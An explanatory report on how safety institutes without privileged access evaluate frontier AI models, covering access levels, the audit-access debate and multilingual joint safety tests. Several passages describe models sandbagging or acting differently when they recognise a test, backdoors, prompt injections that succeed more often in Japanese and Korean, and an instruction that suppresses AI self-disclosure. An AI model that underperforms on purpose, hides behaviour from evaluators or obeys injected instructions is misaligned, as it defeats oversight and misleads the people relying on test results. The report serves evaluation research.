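# How safety institutes outside the United States and China can evaluate frontier AI models they cannot host or inspect

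## What an institute can see of a model, and what it can then claim

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and advises its government on the results. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, describes itself as the first. The Seoul Statement of Intent, a 2024 agreement between governments, lists the role of such institutes as safety research, testing and guidance. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes current proposals for one of the newest. The German institute would write regular risk assessments for the federal government, test whether models can be used for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, study how people might lose control of an AI system, and help to draft technical standards,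 but it would not regulate anyone.

These institutes are most concerned with frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. An institute elsewhere has to judge a model that a foreign company built, runs on its own servers and shows to outsiders on terms it sets. How much the institute can responsibly say about the model's safety depends on how much the company lets it see.

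Politicians have begun to call countries in this position "middle powers". Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, used the phrase for France, Germany and Canada, and by implication for Britain. Many now have an institute. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, along with the European Union and the United States, as members of an international network that runs joint tests. Germany decided to create its institute on 8 June 2026 and announced it on 31 August. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* also counts Brazil and Israel among the later arrivals, and Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From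 Other Countries*, adds India.

### Why the model stays with its developer

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and RAND, an American research organisation, describes them as encoding the model's core capabilities. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying, study it, and train its safeguards away, and the developer cannot recall the copy. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article from mid-2026, warns that stolen weights of current models could speed up cyberattacks. It estimates that models with a comparable jump in biological abilities were plausible within six to twelve months, and warns that their theft could lead to new pandemics. It puts the security of frontier companies at about level 3 on RAND's scale, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff but not attackers with greater resources. Companies that cannot be sure of keeping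 a foreign state out of their own data centres therefore have good reason not to place a copy of the weights in anyone else's.

Hardware is a further obstacle. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that no country besides the United States and China has the capital, energy, chips and talent to build frontier models, and that even serving a finished one takes a lot of computing power. A testing body needs far less computing power than a national economy, but it still needs a cluster of scarce chips, and engineers to run it, for a model that will soon be replaced.

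The developer's home government can also restrict foreign access. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department announced export controls on the weights of certain closed models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* lists that rule as defunct. But in June 2026 the US government went further and ordered the American developer Anthropic to obtain approval before foreign nationals could even use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). *License to Model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

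Most institutes are left with whatever access the company agrees to. Even Britain's institute, which has had some of the best access of any, has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute, and 17 days passed before access returned. The Straits Times reported the reversal in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Wählisch sees a subtler risk in depending on goodwill, since an institute that criticises a company too forcefully may lose its next chance to test.

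### Four kinds of access

Most discussion of what evaluators may see uses terms that Casper, Ezell and colleagues borrowed from software testing and extended in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

With **black-box access**, an evaluator sends inputs to a model and reads the outputs, usually through an API, which lets outsiders query the model while the developer keeps the weights. If an institute has this access before release, it can find a dangerous ability while the company can still respond before the public has the model. Otherwise, it can test only the commercial product after release.

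**Grey-box access** adds some internal signals, such as the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a particular forbidden answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only read outputs and asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With access to probabilities, the tester can calculate the one-in-10,000 figure directly by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word of that answer. This method works only for wordings the tester thought to score.

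**White-box access** lets an evaluator examine the whole system, including the weights, the activations (the values that pass between the model's layers as it works) and the gradients, which show how the output would shift if any input or weight changed slightly. The evaluator can use the gradients to calculate which changes push the model towards a harmful reply, rather than guess at prompts that might break the safeguards. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples, to check for dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues describe a variant called "de facto" white-box access, where outsiders can run any procedure they like on the model through a remote interface but cannot copy its weights. This would in principle let an institute inspect everything in a model without holding a copy.

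**Outside-the-box access** covers the material around the model, including training data, documentation, source code, logs and the developer's own test results. It lets an evaluator check whether a test's questions and answers were in the training data. If they were, a high score is weak evidence of ability. Neither querying the model nor inspecting its weights can settle this reliably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that black-, grey- and white-box access each include the level before, while outside-the-box access is separate. A company can share documents without giving access to the model, and the publisher of an open-weight model, which anybody can download, may release the weights without the documents.

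The borders between these categories are not firm, as fine-tuning shows most clearly. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* puts custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes training the model on one's own data as grey-box and changing the mathematical objective of the training as white-box. So an institute that reports "grey-box access" tells its readers little unless it also lists what it was able to do.

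### Information and time

According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator needs three things: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

They sort the information into four kinds: what went into the training data, how the company deploys the model, what its internal tests found, and which safeguards it has put around the model. A company can disclose each kind in more or less detail. On internal tests, it might give yes-or-no assurances, describe its methods and sample sizes, or hand over full reports and transcripts. OpenAI once assured METR, an American evaluation organisation, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own, which was useful to know but which METR could not check.

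How much of its access an evaluator can use depends on how much time it has. In a week or two, a team can run the tests it already has and find obvious weaknesses. It usually cannot build new tests, repair broken ones, or do much elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out a model's abilities. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. Britain's institute and the evaluation firm Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

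From these parts Charnock and colleagues assemble three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each includes everything in the level before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, including versions without refusal training, the model's written reasoning, and a switch for the safety filters | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, word probabilities and filter responses | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective and full access to the filters |
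| Training data | Topics excluded, dual-use topics included | Same as AL1 | Detailed breakdown and curation methods |
| Deployment | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools and permissions | Adds tool configurations and sampling settings | Adds the design of the software that turns the model into an agent |
| Developer's own tests | Assertions about results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
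| Safeguards | List of measures, filter design, performance figures | Same as AL1 | Adds filter thresholds, safety datasets and staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, where release depends on the result |

Although AL1 is described as "black-box" access, it requires a version of the model without refusal training and the ability to turn off the filters, so that testers can distinguish what the model can do from what the company has trained it to refuse. An institute that tests through the same API as any paying customer has neither, so its access falls below AL1. The evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also fell below AL1 because testers had too little time, whatever other access they had.

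Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the European code ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods), but concede that the code can be read in other ways. They found no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model by January 2026, though they worked from public information and private arrangements may be better than they knew. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for companies because they think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and expect existing technical and legal safeguards to deal with most of the remaining risk.

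Developers have reasons to be slow to grant deeper access. Evaluators who learn which prompts defeat a filter have knowledge that would help an attacker. Researchers have used word probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture, and a determined outsider might recover parts of the weights from gradients and activations. Safeguards such as remote interfaces, confidentiality agreements and expiring accounts reduce these risks, but company staff have to set them up and supervise the evaluators, often in the weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues judge that other industries have largely solved such problems, but say that some of the technical tools are not yet efficient enough for large-scale use.

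The three dimensions can partly make up for one another. Access to word probabilities, for example, saves time by reducing the number of samples a test needs. But a team with only five days can make little use of extensive documentation. And a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find by querying, even for an evaluator who has read all the training data. Researchers have only begun to test experimentally how much the deeper kinds of access change results.

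### Showing an ability and ruling one out

Suppose an institute gives a model access to a mock company network and tells it to break in and steal a file, and the model does so. The institute can now claim that the model can carry out this attack. This is an existence claim, so one verified run is enough to support it. Black-box access is enough to produce that run, and nobody needs to see the model's weights to believe the result.

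A model may fail a test for at least three reasons. It may lack the ability. The institute may have prompted it badly or given it poor tools, and a more patient attacker would have succeeded. Or the model may be holding back, either because it was trained to refuse or because it recognised the test and performed below its best, which researchers call sandbagging. These reasons can look the same from the outside, so a failed run alone does not establish that the model cannot do the task, which would be an absence claim.

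Repeating the test gives only limited evidence that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails all of 300 independent attempts, the institute can say with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate is below about 1 per cent (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of attempts). A model that succeeds once in 200 tries would be within that limit and still have the ability. The limit also applies only to attempts of the kind the institute made, whereas an attacker will search for a prompt that works and reuse it.

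Deeper access helps an institute rule out other explanations for a model's failure on a test. Reading the model's written reasoning, or testing a version without refusal training, shows whether the model failed because it refused. More time and the right to fine-tune make poor elicitation a less likely explanation, because bad prompting probably isn't why a model still fails after training on the task itself. Charnock and colleagues point to probes, small detectors that read a model's activations, as a possible way to catch sandbagging. Even with all this access, the conclusion that a model lacks a capability is still an inference. An institute that has found nothing can report how hard it looked, with what access and for how long, and be more confident the harder it looked. Recent proposals for levels of assurance are attempts to put that confidence on a common scale.

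A claim that a model can do something can also be wrong. The model may have memorised the solution, or the scoring may have counted a near miss as a success. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but a customer may not be able to get the same results from the finished product. An institute can find these errors by checking the run it has, whereas a claim that something will never happen has no equivalent run to check.

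### Is black-box access enough?

The debate over how much access an evaluator needs goes back largely to two 2024 papers, which are less opposed than their titles and abstracts make them sound.

Casper and colleagues argue that a model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so an evaluator with black-box access must guess which ones matter. Guessing has a poor record at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors. Black-box access also hides the system's components, so when a system declines a request, the evaluator may not know whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. And a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. White-box methods address each of these problems because they let evaluators search more efficiently, examine components separately and look for abilities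 that ordinary prompts don't reveal. Casper and colleagues conclude that audits requiring more scrutiny need more access, and that no reader can interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had.

Cen and Alur (2024) conclude in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least black-box access, meaning the right to query the trained model. They reason that the same training data, training procedure, or architecture without its weights can produce very different models, depending on a company's other choices. Disclosing any of these therefore reveals less about the system people will actually use than access to the trained model does, and querying is the weakest form of that access. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component as well.

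They list four advantages of black-box access. First, it exposes few trade secrets. Second, it lets an auditor test situations that have not yet arisen, including before release. Third, it does not depend on how the model works inside, so one standard test can serve many systems and still work if the architecture changes. Fourth, AI systems are well suited to such testing. An auditor can put thousands of applications to a hiring algorithm at little cost, whereas human recruiters would be slow and on their best behaviour.

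Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not always sufficient. It cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and they expect that auditors will often need word probabilities or other additional information. They still disagree with Casper and colleagues, who want deep access by default wherever the stakes are high. Cen and Alur think full access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work across many systems cannot be tailored to the internals of each.

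Whether sampling outputs is enough depends largely on the claim the auditor wants to make. Cen and Alur's running example is a New York City law on hiring software, which requires auditors to compare how often a tool selects candidates of different races and sexes. Those rates are averages over ordinary cases, which sampling measures well. A safety institute more often wants to know whether a rare and terrible output exists. The objections of Casper and colleagues carry more weight for that question, at least when no such output appears to exist.

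One of the four advantages has also become less reliable. Cen and Alur wrote that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice, but a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it. By 2025 this was an active concern. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research found low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but raised the concern that the model's awareness of being tested might explain them.

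Cen and Alur suggest that an audit works like a statistical hypothesis test, with the starting hypothesis serving as a legal presumption. Whoever wants to overturn the presumption must provide the evidence. If a government presumes a model safe, an institute with only black-box access needs to find one counterexample, and if it finds none, the model goes ahead. If a government presumes a frontier model dangerous, somebody must provide evidence that the danger is absent, and black-box results alone will rarely be strong enough. How much access is "sufficient" therefore depends partly on the political choice of which presumption to adopt.

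Who evaluates a model also matters. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in industries such as aviation, finance and telecommunications, and found that public bodies were most involved where the information was sensitive, the risks uncertain and the checks expensive. They recommend that governments take part directly in grey- and white-box evaluation, which might require hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the EU. They suggest that private firms under public oversight may handle black-box testing more efficiently. The study describes how existing regimes divide the work, but did not measure which arrangement works best. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that outside access to frontier models is often black-box only and at the developer's discretion. Many public institutes are therefore limited to the kind of testing that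 Stein and colleagues suggest private firms may do more efficiently.

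## The international network's joint tests in local languages

Even an institute that can only query a model has staff who speak the country's language and know its law, expertise the developer may lack. A model that refuses a request in English may comply with it in Japanese, and an American company may be slow to notice. Checking for this requires only black-box access. Since 2024, a network of ten governments has shared some of this work.

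### The Network and its members

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its mission statement, published by Canada's industry department (ISED) as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), names ten founding members, the same ten that belong today: the United States, eight other countries and the European Union. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

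Members describe the Network's purpose differently. British ministers talk about public trust, which they think AI adoption depends on. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the standards agency NIST, takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). NIST adds that CAISI will keep advocating for US interests in the Network's discussions. Other members therefore cannot count on CAISI to use its standing with American developers on their behalf. CAISI's predecessor helped lead the Network's first joint exercise, but no American body is named among the participants in the second or third.

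### Three exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B (both open-weight) | One closed and one open-weight model, both unnamed |
| Languages | 14 in one of three tests | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu |
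| Tasks | Public benchmarks of mathematics, reading and multilingual ability | Up to 699 prompts per language on five kinds of harm | 156 agent tasks per language on fraud and data leaks |
| Grading | Scores on the benchmarks | One judge model, checked by human raters | Two judge models, checked by human raters |

The first exercise was a rehearsal that measured ability rather than safety. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran Llama on a set of school mathematics problems. Singapore's team scored the model at 89.9%, Britain's at 94.8% and the American team at 96.4%. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) recounts that the teams then shared their code and transcripts, and traced the gap to different limits on answer length and to the way their software extracted the final answer. Singapore's corrected score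 was 96.2%. On reading comprehension, where the teams deliberately wrote different prompts, scores ran from 73.3 to 82.7. The differences on both tests appeared before the teams changed the language.

Only the American team ran the multilingual benchmark. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team gave the model worked examples in English for every question, even those in other languages, so the test may have caused some of the gap. The institutes concluded that native speakers should help write the next test.

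In February 2025 the nine members other than the United States turned to testing safeguards. The test, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), used 400 prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. Another 48, on private and sensitive information, came from AnswerCarefully, a Japanese dataset. The remaining 251 were prompt injections, which are instructions meant to override a model's earlier instructions, for example to make it reveal a password. Raters counted a response as acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm.

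On average, raters accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's, and every language was within roughly 10 to 15 percentage points of English. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, scoring about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below it for the other.

The gaps were much wider for prompt injection. In Japan's own run of the test, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. South Korea's raters found 127 cases in which a model gave substantively different responses in Korean and English. In 98 of them, the attack had worked only in Korean. In French, both models did slightly better than in English on requests for private information and 8 to 10 points worse on injections. The overall gap was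 about 1 point, so an institute that published only the average would have hidden the larger gap on injections. Language seems to have mattered less for plain harmful requests than for attempts to trick the model.

A separate part of the exercise covered cybersecurity, with over 130,000 prompts and 40 agent tasks, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

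The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which are models that plan and use tools to carry out a task. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. In the first, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In the second, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. In the third, the request was innocent but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a batch of tweets when one of them included a password. All the tools were simulated, so a mistake could not hurt anyone.

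The larger, closed model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks depending on the language, with a mean of 46%. The smaller open one passed between 14% and 35%, with a mean of 23%. The closed model did best in English, but the open one did not, and no language was consistently safer across risks.

These pass rates are lower than the acceptability rates of February 2025, and Seah and colleagues suggest, with caveats, that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots. The scoring makes that hard to judge, because an agent failed if it did something harmful, refused an innocent request or, on the careless-handling tasks, could not work the tools. About 30% of innocent tasks in English failed in execution. An incompetent agent could therefore get the same score as a dangerous one. The sample was also small. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way,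 so most rankings of one language above another are weak evidence of a real difference.

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office also tested two open models on hacking tasks in English. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports faults in the test machines in 13% to 40% of the failed tasks. These faults may have made the models look less capable than they were.

### Building a test in a local language

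The work starts with a list of harms and a set of English prompts for each. Institutes usually borrow public prompts because writing new ones is slow, but developers may have trained on the public ones, whose writers also had particular countries in mind. Few public tasks existed for the agent tests, so the institutes had to rewrite some chatbot questions as orders, changing "how can I do this" to "do this for me". Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them.

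The next step is translation, usually by machine with a native speaker correcting the result. Canada's institute handled Cantonese and found that the software kept switching to Mandarin and simplified characters, so the translator had to redo much of the text. The institute's Farsi prompts were in formal language, although people may chat with a model in informal Farsi, which is substantially different. English names left in the Farsi text also mixed two scripts that run in opposite directions, so any weakness the test found might have come from the mixed scripts and not from Farsi.

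Testing agents in another language also requires translating their tools. If a translator changes a person's name in the task but not in the simulated address book, the agent cannot find the person and fails the task. The institutes translated about 1,000 tools and could not test all of them. Seah and colleagues say that such errors made the safety results less reliable.

Even an accurately translated prompt can fail to test for harm, because what counts as harm depends on local law. One prompt in the February exercise treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a work under copyright. Canada's reviewer pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested anything. The same reviewer had translated the prompts for Hong Kong readers but was judging the answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. South Korea's team found a case in which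 only one of the two models gave an answer that fitted Korean law. A test needs a target country as well as a target language, but the institutes often chose the country only after they had begun.

In February 2025 Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages, while Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems. Most languages had a single run. The models often answered in a different language from the question. One answered Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. In Japan's test, 62% of certain models' outputs on the MLCommons prompts were in English.

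Poor language skills can also make a model look safe. In one French test, a model had instructions to avoid technical subjects such as space travel, and the user asked it to decode a question about the Moon landings. The model passed because it wrongly decoded the question as one about the world's largest country. A more capable model would have decoded it correctly and might have failed. A good score in a language the model speaks badly is therefore weak evidence that its successor will be safe.

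### Grading the answers

Reading every response in ten languages would take people too long, so institutes use a judge model, a second AI system that grades the first one's output. In the February exercise, the judge's verdicts differed from those of human raters in 18.9% of cases for Japanese, 15.0% for Telugu, 10.6% for Mandarin, 8.9% for Farsi, 8.3% for French, 6.7% for Korean, and 5% or less for the other four languages. The Farsi test did not include prompt injections, which caused the most disagreement in every language tested with them except English, so its rate might otherwise have been higher.

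The headline rates seem to mix whether a response was acceptable with whether it was a refusal. French raters agreed with the judge about acceptability 97% of the time. Japan published a full breakdown for 400 prompts put to each model. Most of the disagreements there matter little for safety, because in 159 of 218 the human rater and the judge both accepted the response and only the human called it a refusal.

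Japan's raters found 81 of one model's responses unacceptable, and the judge caught 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. In that test, it never flagged a response that the raters had accepted. An institute could therefore trust the judge when it flagged a Japanese response, but would have missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable responses if it had relied on the judge alone.

The judge's most common mistake was to accept a response because it contained a warning. In one example, a user said he had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether he could use it for a DNA test. The model told him what condition the hair had to be in and advised him to consult a professional. The judge rated this response as factual and properly cautious, while the human rater thought it helped the user carry out the test. In a French example, a model instructed not to reveal the password "Delta012"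 said that it could not reveal the password but that it was not "Delta012", and the judge recorded that the attack had failed.

Politeness also complicated the tests. In Farsi, Japanese, Korean and French, the models tended to avoid a blunt "I can't", which might seem rude, and instead gave explanations or changed the subject. The judge usually missed a Farsi refusal unless it came at the start. It also reached different verdicts on equivalent requests for a ballad about a gunslinger with illegal ammunition when the hero had a Western name in English and an Afghan name in Farsi.

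A correction that works for one language may not work for another. Kenya's raters found that the judge marked some safe Kiswahili answers as unsafe, the opposite of what happened in Japan. In the July exercise, disagreement with humans averaged about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other, and was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Both judges were generally too lenient, but they were too strict in Mandarin. An institute that wants to use a judge model has to check it against its own speakers first, especially for languages with few resources.

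Human raters are also an imperfect standard. South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same response again. Canada had only one reviewer for Farsi. French and English raters read nearly the same answer about how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, and only the French rater thought it detailed enough to act on. The rules were sometimes at fault too. Under the February guidelines, a response that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure was acceptable because it carried a warning, and the Cantonese rater applying the rule questioned it.

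Vij and colleagues estimate that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in content rather than noisy rating. Some of the remaining problems have known remedies. In February, Japan's raters could see which model had written a response and what the judge had decided, which may have swayed them. In July, the institutes kept the judges' verdicts off the main rating sheet. Japan and South Korea also proposed replacing the single yes-or-no verdict with several grades of harm.

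The exercises therefore give much better evidence that a safeguard can fail in a particular language than that a model is safer in one language than in another. A native speaker can read a transcript and confirm that a Japanese prompt defeated a safeguard, and the exercises produced many findings of this kind. A claim that a model is safer in Korean than in Telugu depends on two translations, two sets of raters and a judge of uneven quality. The February prompts also covered everyday harms, so they did not show how the models would respond to a request in Telugu for help with a biological weapon.

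### Work since the joint exercises

The models in the first two exercises date from 2024, and newer ones are far more capable, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The Network has moved on to written guidance. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, reports that members agreed evaluators should consider different languages and cultures. Members completed a first guide to testing methods in time for a meeting in Seoul that July. UK AISI's account of that meeting describes the guide and three essays by member institutes but mentions no fourth joint test.

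The British institute has also built its own multilingual test, *RealityTest* (2026), which measures whether a model identifies itself as an AI when asked. It avoids one of the problems with translation by collecting questions from real speakers. The researchers described a situation, such as a chat with a bank's customer service, to 784 people in 49 countries and asked each person what they would write or say to find out whether they were talking to a machine. This produced 3,152 questions in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi and French. Only 31% of them asked directly. Others asked whether the other party was married, or suggested a video call.

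The researchers put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models. Among the text models, the rate of honest answers ranged from 8% to 92%. Language explained only 1% to 3% of the variation. The wording of the question explained 26% for text and 37% for speech, more than the choice of model did. Adding the instruction "Never say you are AI" cut the best performers' disclosure rates to between 3% and 27%.

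The small effect of language is compatible with the Japanese and Korean results, because the study used five widely spoken languages and tested sincere questions about identity rather than attacks. The researchers also took the situations from British and English-language sources and translated them by machine. But the large effect of wording makes the earlier exercises harder to interpret, because they used only one translation of each prompt. When a model fails in Korean and passes in English, the cause may be the language or the wording of that particular sentence. An institute could separate the two by having several speakers write the same request in their own words.

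Developers accept that the problem persists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the industry's own body, describes emerging evidence that safety training can weaken outside English, especially in languages with little training data and in prompts that mix languages. It lists known attacks, including switching languages mid-prompt and writing one language in another's script, and cites the February 2025 exercise as its example of recent testing. An institute with speakers of a language that has little training data can test for these attacks without asking permission, provided the developer's terms of use allow it.

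The testers do not all have to be government staff. In late 2024, Singapore's media and technology regulator and the non-profit Humane Intelligence had over 350 people in nine Asia-Pacific countries probe four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Local people are well placed to recognise insults that a translated list of prompts would leave out.

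### What a small institute gains by pooling

The most obvious gain from joint testing is that each institute needs to find speakers of only a few languages. In the February exercise, each institute rated between one and three languages and got comparable results for ten. Kenya's institute did not need to find a Telugu speaker, and Japan's did not need to find a Kiswahili speaker. Canada covered Cantonese and Farsi, which are foreign to most Canadians but spoken by many immigrants.

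The members also share the work. Singapore ran the tests, wrote the rating guide and put the prompts and metrics on Moonshot, its free testing software, where any government can reuse them. A newcomer such as Germany can start from more than 6,000 translated prompts and a list of mistakes that earlier participants made. But developers can now train on the published prompts, and the set will become less informative with age. Members also still need expertise at home. Australia drew on five outside groups for its part in the exercise, including the national science agency's data laboratory and a university institute, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

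The most lasting benefit of the joint tests may be better methods. Singapore's team would have struggled to find the error in its mathematics score without two other teams' results to compare with. By July, the network was using several lessons from February 2025, such as using more than one judge model and hiding the verdicts from raters.

Pooling their work has not given the institutes greater access to models. The first two exercises used models that anyone could download. The third included a closed model, but the institutes worked from its outputs and written reasoning, and nothing in their reports suggests that they saw it before release. They also kept the results anonymous, which probably made cooperation easier but limits the results' usefulness. A health ministry, for example, cannot tell from the published figures whether the chatbot in its clinics is unsafe in Kiswahili.

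Members also have no evident duty to tell one another what they find. In February 2026, the Network had still not settled what evaluators should disclose. In one of the essays from the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for jailbreaks and sensitive data on cyberattacks and weapons. These exceptions are reasonable, but they cover the findings that an institute without good access would most want from one that has it.

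Agreements between pairs of institutes could fill this gap, and Britain has signed several. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises its May 2026 agreement with Australia's institute to collaborate on best practice in evaluation and share research findings. The Cabinet Office's October agreement with Canada, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), is more detailed. The two governments will hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, emerging risks and evaluation methods. They will also work together on security standards and share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

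Canada probably benefits most from the sharing of sensitive reports, because British testers see some models before release and could warn Canadian colleagues about findings they cannot publish. Most of the Network's members are not in the Five Eyes and would need another channel for such reports. The two sides make a weaker commitment on joint work, promising only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The announcement does not commit Britain to letting Canadian staff query a model it is testing, and it sets no penalty if either side stops sharing.

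Britain may not be free to promise more, because its own access depends on the companies. In an earlier agreement, the British and American institutes went further, committing in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. That agreement did not stop the White House from interrupting British testing in September 2026.

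## Testing through an API: the network's 2026 guide

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their guide, *Best Practice*, in time for their July 2026 meeting in Seoul. They wrote it for third-party evaluators (testers outside the company that built the model) and drew heavily on a draft by NIST. An evaluator can follow most of its advice with only a customer account on the developer's API.

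The guide covers automated evaluation, in which software, often a judge model, grades the answers. It focuses on capability tests that others have already written, because the network's members expect new evaluators to start with these.

The guide leaves out much of what a safety institute does. It does not cover red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards, or even automated checks of whether a model refuses harmful requests. It also omits tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), assessments that need a specialist's judgement, and studies of how much a model helps people compared with, say, a web search. For agents, it mostly refers readers to other documents, though members think many of the same practices apply. The guide therefore largely leaves out the subjects of two of the Network's three joint exercises, safeguards and agents.

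The guide also gives no advice on how to interpret results, so an institute that follows it will have a carefully measured score but will have to decide for itself whether the score should concern ministers. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the British institute's first year or so of testing, warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. The institute planned to run these tests first, over a few days. A surprising result would lead to one or two weeks of manual work and then, if necessary, several weeks with outside experts. The institute did not know how often the quick tests would miss something that the slower ones would find.

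### From a question to a score

An evaluator first decides why to test the model, then defines the construct, which is the specific ability the test should measure. "Ability to answer graduate-level questions about viruses without searching the internet" is a better construct than "dangerous knowledge of biology" because two evaluators could agree on which questions belong in the test. The Network asks evaluators to write down what the construct excludes. It also asks them to measure the construct's components separately, because a model that fails a virology question in Korean may know the virology but have misread the Korean.

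The next step is to choose the tests. Inspect and Moonshot, the free testing packages from Britain and Singapore, come with many public tests installed. Members advise evaluators to read some questions by hand, and to check how hard they are and whether the developer may have trained on them. If every leading model gets nearly full marks, the test can't show which is stronger. Human scores help readers judge whether a score of 10% is poor or impressive. Members also warn that automated testing favours abilities that are easy to mark by machine, which may not be the ones the institute cares about.

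The evaluator then divides the questions into three sets that do not overlap. The exploratory set, perhaps two to five questions, is for trying things out by hand. The tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, is for elicitation. The remaining 20–30% form the evaluation set. Nobody looks at these questions until the tuning is finished, and only these count towards the reported score.

Without this split, luck can inflate the score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions, and each prompt has a 50% chance of producing a correct answer to any question. The best of the 20 will probably score 60% or more. Testing that prompt on new questions would expose the error. The Network calls tuning and scoring on the same questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

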